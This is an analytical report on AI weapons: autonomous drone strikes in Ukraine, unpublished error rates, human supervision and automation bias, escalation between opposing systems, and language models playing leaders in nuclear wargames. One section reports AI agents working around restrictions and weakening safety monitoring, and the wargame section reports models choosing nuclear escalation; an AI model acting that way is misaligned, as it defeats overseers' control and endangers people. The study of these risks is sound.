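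Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, was supposed to find the exact point to hit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises the investigation, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

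Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that the drone was autonomous. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones carried the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the software had been trained to attack.

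This is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it crashed, but weaker evidence about what the software was doing. A drone without an antenna could fly to a set of coordinates, so the case for automatic targeting depends on the code, which outsiders have not been able to examine. The software also may not have picked out a propane tank before the drone hit the wall.

Nearly all of the evidence also comes from Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but that does not show what software was on them. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

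Earlier reporting supports the Ukrainian account. On July 3, three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers in the region. Ukrainian officials therefore did not invent the claim afterwards to explain the deaths. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

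The label "fully autonomous" is debatable. People chose the petrol station and let the software choose where to aim. Under the American categories, that might count as a semi-autonomous attack, because an operator had selected the target. If the operators specified only an area and a type of object, the attack looks more like an autonomous one.

The strike is also weak evidence on whether recognition software can tell civilians from soldiers. The drone killed three people because it flew into a building, which a simple pre-programmed drone could also have done. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the wall. If the strike had gone as planned, the drone would have hit propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, which might have killed more people. Better recognition software would not have reduced that danger, because the drone's operators chose the destination.

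### Ukraine's test near Bakhmut

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, of a test two years earlier in which Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones to kill people. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the drones, ten quadcopters, were tested once, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. They flew several kilometres to an assigned area and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked them with no human involvement.

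Kokhanovskyy said that the operators had no video or other connection to the drones. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. His company has not repeated the test. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports at least two deaths in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, and Toggweiler adds in *Ukraine* that the drones destroyed a truck.

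The evidence is much thinner than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes from one man who makes drones and could benefit from the publicity, though he also has some reason to keep quiet, since the test seems to go beyond what Ukraine officially allows. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal dates it to around mid-2024, while SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Bakhmut, the best-known of which took place in 2023. Сизов (2026) reports in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* that the developers said dead soldiers and wrecked equipment turned up in the area afterwards, but the area was under constant attack, so this does not show which weapon was responsible.

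Even if the account were complete and accurate, ten attacks without a mistake would support only an error rate below about 26% for the drones, and that assumes the attacks were independent trials. The test also didn't require the software to tell soldiers from civilians. If the drones attacked everything they recognised, civilians' safety depended on whoever judged that there were none in the area.

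### Published hit rates

The best-known figures from Ukraine measure how often drone attacks succeed, not the danger to bystanders. In a March 2025 report, Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Drones with the TFL-1, a guidance module that costs about $50 and is made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, are claimed to succeed up to four times as often as drones that an operator steers for the whole flight.

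If 15% of attacks succeed, an army needs about seven drones on average to hit a target, compared with between one and two if 75% succeed. That explains why both armies want the technology. It may also make attacks safer for bystanders, because fewer drones would miss and come down elsewhere.

The figures are too imprecise to show whether this happens. Bondar's is an estimate rather than the result of a published trial, and "up to four times" is a best case given without a starting rate. Both mainly concern drones that finish an attack after a person has chosen the target, so they measure how well the guidance works, not how often software would choose the wrong target by itself.

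Other numbers are easy to mistake for hit rates. Euromaidan Press reports that two types of Ukrainian interceptor accounted for 43% of the Molniyas brought down in March 2026. That is a share of successful interceptions, so it excludes interceptors that missed.

Combat footage would test a recogniser more fairly than pictures from a range. Сизов reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. Analysts could keep some of this footage out of training, label what it shows and count the recogniser's mistakes on it. The test would still not include new disguises that the enemy tries later.

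### Lessons from self-driving cars

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) uses evidence from self-driving cars because armies share so little. American operators of these cars must report crashes to a federal regulator. Of the crashes reported in California in 2023, Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, attributes 50% to possible false detections, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there and another vehicle hits it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users. Missed objects accounted for 10% and bad planning for 7%.

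The developers had anticipated only the last two kinds of failure, which make up 17% of the crashes. The others emerged once the cars were on public roads. This is perhaps her most useful finding for weapons, because it roughly shows how much a well-funded industry can overlook before it has real experience. She concludes that armies must test AI weapons physically as well as in simulation.

A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how failures can combine. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The car detected her and braked but still struck her, and she fell underneath it. It had no sensor for objects below it, and its software did not keep track of where she had gone. The car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Each action made some sense given the sensor data at that moment. A drone that loses sight of a person behind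 a wall could make a similar mistake.

The percentages are shares of crashes, not crashes per mile, so they do not show whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Cummings notes that only about 30% of crashes among human drivers involve a car struck from behind, but the share for self-driving cars could also be higher because they have fewer crashes of other kinds. She inferred the "possible false detections" from how the cars behaved.

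Comparing AI weapons with self-driving cars can overstate or understate the weapons' risks. A car must handle traffic for hours without hurting anyone, while a drone may fly for only minutes over a battlefield with few civilians. But an enemy will try to make the drone fail, whereas other drivers usually try to avoid a crash. Cummings adds that self-driving cars still depend on remote human help, which a drone without a radio link cannot get.

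### AI agents that exceed their instructions

General-purpose AI agents can also fail by doing more than anyone asked. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

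None of these incidents involved a weapon, and a list of them does not give a failure rate. They are most relevant to military systems built from similar models, such as the agents the Pentagon plans to use in campaign planning and targeting. An agent ordered to finish a target list by dawn might, for example, find a way around a slow approval step. The incidents have little bearing on the Molniya, whose recogniser sorts images and has no instructions to reinterpret. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues more broadly that machine-learning weapons adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. That may become true of some weapons, but it poorly describes a recogniser whose settings stay fixed after training.

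Cummings considers generative AI, the kind behind these agents, highly unsuitable for weapons. Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which much older models did poorly in mathematics and scored at most 53% in spatial reasoning, but AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures. Her concern about unpredictable actions still applies, since the 2026 incidents involved far more capable models.

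### Error rates that nobody has published

The most important missing figure is how often an AI weapon attacks something it should not. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published this rate for drones that choose their own targets. Nobody outside Russia knows how many autonomous Molniyas have been launched, so the crash in Zaporizhzhia could be one failure in ten flights or one in a thousand. Other unknowns include how much less accurate the weapons are at the front than on the test range, and how often human crews attack the wrong target in the same conditions.

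Armies have a reason to keep these failures secret, since an enemy who learned that a drone fails in fog would know when to move. But secrecy also slows learning. Cummings points out that airlines solved many early problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, while self-driving car companies don't share theirs and armies rarely do.

Armies may keep what they know secret, so a lack of public figures does not prove that the builders are ignorant. But the builders may also lack figures for drones that have no radio link. Small Wars Journal notes that such drones may leave no operator logs or video. The AI Molniya that Ukraine intercepted in July carried a circuit designed to blow it up when someone opened the cover. Unless another aircraft films the attack or someone recovers a working computer from the wreckage, no one can count how often the software chose the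 wrong target.

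## Whether human supervision catches the errors

An army may not know how often its software chooses the wrong target, but it might still use the software safely if it has good evidence that human reviewers catch most of the mistakes. Suppose the software proposes a wrong target in a fraction *e* of cases, and a reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those. The share of proposals that end in a wrong attack is then *e*(1 − *c*). If *e* is 10% and *c* is 90%, that share is 1%. If the software turns out to be three times worse than expected, the share is still only 3%.

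To catch errors, a reviewer needs enough time to examine each proposal, information from outside the system that made it, the authority to refuse it, and a willingness to disagree with a machine that is usually right. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control.

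### Experiments with AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice that came at random from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice could be right or wrong, and it was labelled as coming from an adviser that had finished extensive testing or was still undergoing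 it.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. A moderate background in AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. People who had done well during practice were less willing.

Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The participants also had little judgement of their own to rely on. During practice, with no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. The experiment is better evidence of how people use advice on a task they can barely do than of how a trained analyst would behave.

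For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

Those percentages make supervision look better than it was, because they appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92% of errors, since a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had nothing to change.

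The cadets did pay attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had finished testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it, so it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

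Real supervision could be worse than these results suggest. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a drone operator who sees a box already drawn around a "tank" has no earlier answer to defend. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut a recogniser's error rate from 10% to 2%, but operators relax and catch 40% of its mistakes instead of 90%. The share of wrong attacks would rise from 1% to 1.2%.

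### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote, so it is not an AI weapon, but its crews had much the same job as people who supervise one.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar, coming straight at them. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,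 so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had few ways to check the screen, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. ARI, an American AI policy group, puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds, drawing on a study by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army. The British summary says the crew had about a minute to decide and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. If so, they had time to avoid the mistake but no good reason to wait.

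The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. About ten days later, a battery shot down a US Navy fighter. A tactical director with the authority to withhold fire had ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know the order would lead the system to fire or forgot under pressure.

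Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. Teaching crews to distrust their machines would also be risky. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

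### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli program called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that the program marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

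If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of those errors. Spending longer on the same record might not have helped much either, unless the officer could compare it with another source.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

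Outsiders cannot settle this, because they have neither the program's output nor the approval records. But even if Kahn and colleagues' explanation is correct, human review would not be a reliable safeguard. If commanders accept a 10% chance that a target is the wrong person, an officer can follow the rules carefully and still approve many wrong targets. The officer would not be showing automation bias, because the commanders would have accepted those errors in advance.

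### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. Anonymous US officials and weapons evidence point to an American strike, but as of June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths.

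The best-supported explanation is out-of-date intelligence. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the school was walled off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody had added them to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, similarly describes an analyst's note that was missed and computer systems that did not share information.

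Reviewers who checked the target against that database would have seen the same incorrect information. They could have found better information elsewhere. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a website and had been online for years.

According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases flagged intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. If so, heeding the computer's warning would have helped, but the commanders approved the strike despite having a reason to doubt the target and the authority to stop it.

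AI's role is less clear. Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They thought the base had probably come from a target list compiled over decades, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have detected the change. Bloomberg later reported that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting program, had recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

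Both accounts could be true, because a program that takes targets from a faulty list will recommend faulty targets. It is not publicly known whether anyone relied on Maven's recommendation, how long reviewers looked at the site, or whether officers working without Maven would have attacked it too. Military investigators submitted their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, but the Pentagon had not published them as of October 23. The retired general David Petraeus said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but it does not show how carefully that person checked.

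AI may also have contributed to errors by speeding up the campaign. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Before the war, one Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, which is 15 minutes for 2,000 people and 25 hours for 20. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, and staff had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, so this calculation shows only how a smaller staff can leave too little time for checking.

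Advocates of Maven say it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence of this. But the rise in civilian deaths does not prove that the software was at fault, since deaths can also rise when an army attacks more targets.

### Ways to improve supervision

Better-designed screens could help reviewers use their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A targeting program could, for example, require an analyst to label an image before seeing the software's label.

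Human supervision could catch many of an AI system's errors. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 6.4% of objects (0.40 × 0.16). The real figure would be higher because some images are hard for everyone, though Maven has probably improved since then. But an analyst who simply approves Maven's answers would catch none of its errors.

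Training is another option. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not prove that training works, because the cadets differed from the public in other ways and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the cause. Training would not have given the Tornado's attackers a view of the wider airspace or corrected the entry for Minab.

Software can also check people's work. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The software could catch a stale record by comparing it with recent images or public websites, but it would miss the error if it only checked the record against another military database that had copied the same entry.

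ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must fire immediately would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven.

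Part of the evidence for those figures comes from a laboratory study of drivers looking at traffic. Five seconds may be enough to notice a bus beside a tank, but not to discover that a supposed barracks is a school. ARI itself calls the delay necessary but not sufficient. It also argues that Patriot crews with ten seconds or less could not meaningfully override their system, which makes five seconds look too short, although the exemption for defensive systems would probably cover the Patriot. A longer minimum for buildings would make more sense, since a building will usually still be there in an hour.

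A minimum delay cannot help with a drone that has no radio link. A commander could instead approve an area, a period and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles on one stretch of road between 2 and 3 a.m. That leaves hours to check for civilians before launch, but some may arrive after the check. If civilian vehicles enter the road at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − exp(−*t*/10). That is about 10% for a one-hour mission and 45% for a six-hour one. This kind of supervision is therefore much stronger for short missions in empty places. The commander still cannot stop the drone if it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle once it is there.

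## How AI weapons could start or widen a war

Even if a weapon rarely errs by itself, many such weapons together can be dangerous. Suppose two hostile countries each patrol a disputed strait with armed drones that return fire, and each has tested its own drones thoroughly. If one drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires, the other side's drones will fire back as designed, and the first side's drones will then do the same. Tests of each weapon alone would not show how far the exchange could go.

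### Opposing systems that react to each other

Whether the shooting dies out depends on how both sides program their drones to return fire. If country A's drones fire an average of 1.5 shots for each shot they detect and country B's fire 0.6, each exchange multiplies the shooting by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6), so it fades. If B resets its drones to fire 0.8 shots, the multiplier becomes 1.2, and after 20 exchanges the fire is about 38 times as heavy as at the start (1.2²⁰). At ten seconds per exchange, that takes just over three minutes. Real drones would run out of ammunition, and commanders might step in. But A may not know that B changed its settings, and the two countries are unlikely to share their software for joint testing.

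In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) sets law and ethics aside, assumes that the weapons usually work, and asks how much harm one could do between starting to fail and being corrected by a person. He calls this the weapon's damage potential. It depends on the warhead, the type of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

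The same targeting error would do very different amounts of damage in different weapons. Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor and software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator knows or suspects is there. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A reusable drone that needed no approval to fire could hit several wrong targets in one flight.

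Launching a single-use drone such as the Harpy is already a decision to use force. But a commander could send a reusable drone on patrol during a standoff, before anyone had decided to fight. If the drone then found something that matched its target criteria, its software would in effect determine whether hostilities began.

Scharre also adds up the damage that all weapons of one type could do, since they could all make the same mistake at once. Such an error would be hard to explain to an opponent. A government that loses a patrol boat to one stray drone may accept an apology, but an attack by 50 drones in the same minute would look deliberate.

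### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

Scharre illustrates the idea with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Opposing drone fleets could be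 just as complex and tightly coupled, and each side would hide its half of the system from the other.

Heavy use can also make an error likely to happen even if it is very unlikely on any one occasion. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which made up 18% of the system's 11 engagements in that campaign. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A Pentagon task force estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was tiny.

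The same arithmetic applies to drones on patrol. If 1,000 drones patrol continuously for 30 days, they fly 720,000 hours. Even if each drone wrongly attacks an average of once per million hours, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − exp(−0.72), or about 51%. Testers would need about three million hours without an error to support such a low rate by the 3/*n* rule.

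Perrow's theory is less helpful in deciding whether a particular weapon is too dangerous. Any accident with a constant chance above zero becomes almost certain over enough time, so "inevitable" could mean once a month or once in 10,000 years. Scharre acknowledges that nuclear power has become much safer since Three Mile Island, and that designers often cannot predict a complex system's accident rate. The theory is a better argument for limiting the damage from an accident. In Scharre's view, the Patriot crews did this in 2003, because they could halt their batteries after two errors, before many more occurred.

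### The stock market crash of May 6, 2010

Financial markets show what can happen when rivals' programs interact faster than people can follow. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 10% in minutes. American regulators concluded that a fund manager triggered the fall by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of another share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale finished within about 20 minutes, although Scharre notes that it would normally have taken several hours.

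A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can drive up its own sales without any program malfunctioning. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, it sells 900 in the next. If high-speed trading programs then pass those contracts back and forth and push the volume up to 40,000, it sells 3,600, even if no one has bought the contracts to hold.

A short pause in trading helped stop the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that an automatic safeguard halted E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

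The cause of the crash is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash. Investigators had detailed trading records and years to study them, but after a clash between two drone fleets, each government would have only its own records and perhaps hours to decide whether the other side had meant to attack.

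All E-Mini trades went through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once, but in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". An army could build in its own pause, for example by requiring new approval after its drones fire a certain number of shots. That would end fighting set off by a false alarm, but it would also leave the army exposed if the attack were real. Two rivals could agree to install the same limit, but each would need a way to check that the other had done so.

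In another respect, the comparison overstates the danger of AI weapons. Trading programs can act many times a second, whereas a drone may need minutes to reach its target and carries little ammunition. That delay gives people a chance to intervene if they still have a link to the drones. The comparison therefore fits missile defences, which have seconds to react, better than it fits slow drones at sea.

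### Whether fewer soldiers at risk means more wars

AI weapons could also make war more likely even if they work as intended. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a government that sends machines in place of soldiers loses fewer of its own people and so faces less opposition at home to going to war. This would make it easier for the government to invade a weaker country. Small clashes between strong countries would also become easier to start, and some of them would grow.

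Better engineering could make this problem worse rather than solve it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They worry that the more capable the machines are, the fewer soldiers a government has to risk. They also expect weaker countries that can no longer inflict casualties on an invading army to turn to terrorism and attacks on civilians.

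Total harm depends on how many wars there are as well as how deadly each one is. If AI weapons cut deaths in the average war by 30%, total deaths would still rise once wars became more than about 43% more frequent (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). Nobody has measured either effect. The argument that AI weapons would make wars more frequent assumes that casualties restrain governments, which is plausible for democracies but clearly not true everywhere. Russia, for example, has continued its war in Ukraine despite very heavy losses.

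Losing a machine may provoke a government less than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is only one case, but if shooting down drones carries little risk of retaliation, countries may do it more often, and may send more drones into places where others will shoot at them. There could then be more clashes, each less likely to spread, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

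### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces also want general-purpose AI models to help with planning, and several researchers have tested how such models behave when they play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They still chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

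In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

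Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war, in 95% of the games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused it twice by making GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse. GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive under a deadline, crossing the threshold for tactical use in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

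The 95% figure probably overstates how often the players used nuclear weapons. It appears to count any choice ranked at or above tactical use, including a threat of a strategic strike. In one game Claude chose that threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the 95% as threats. The games also had winners and losers, and in some a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain all of the change in GPT-5.2.

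A small experiment suggests that whether AI players escalate depends heavily on the goals they are given. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves rather than choose from a list, so they do not claim to know why their results differ from Payne's.

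The largest test, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in up to 22% of answers. When researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

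Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). A low rate per decision is therefore less reassuring in a crisis that requires many decisions.

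Small changes in a prompt can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a deliberately amoral game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. Testers could therefore find a model restrained and miss the conditions in which it is not, although these rates do not predict what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

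None of these experiments shows how a government with AI advisers would behave. The models played leaders, but real leaders would have other advisers, could ask for more information and would fear for their own lives. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', although they cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

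Planners disagree about what such games are good for. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could help leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) counters that nobody should use these games for planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, partly because a model acting as referee can itself introduce escalation. Planners can reasonably treat a game that ends in war as a warning of a danger they had missed, but they would have poor evidence that a plan is safe if the game stayed peaceful.

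### AI in nuclear warning and command

Outsiders know little about how much nuclear-armed states already use AI in their warning and command systems. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make those decisions. The seven states' promises make an automatic launch less likely, but they do not cover the software that detects missiles, analyses intelligence or drafts options for a leader.

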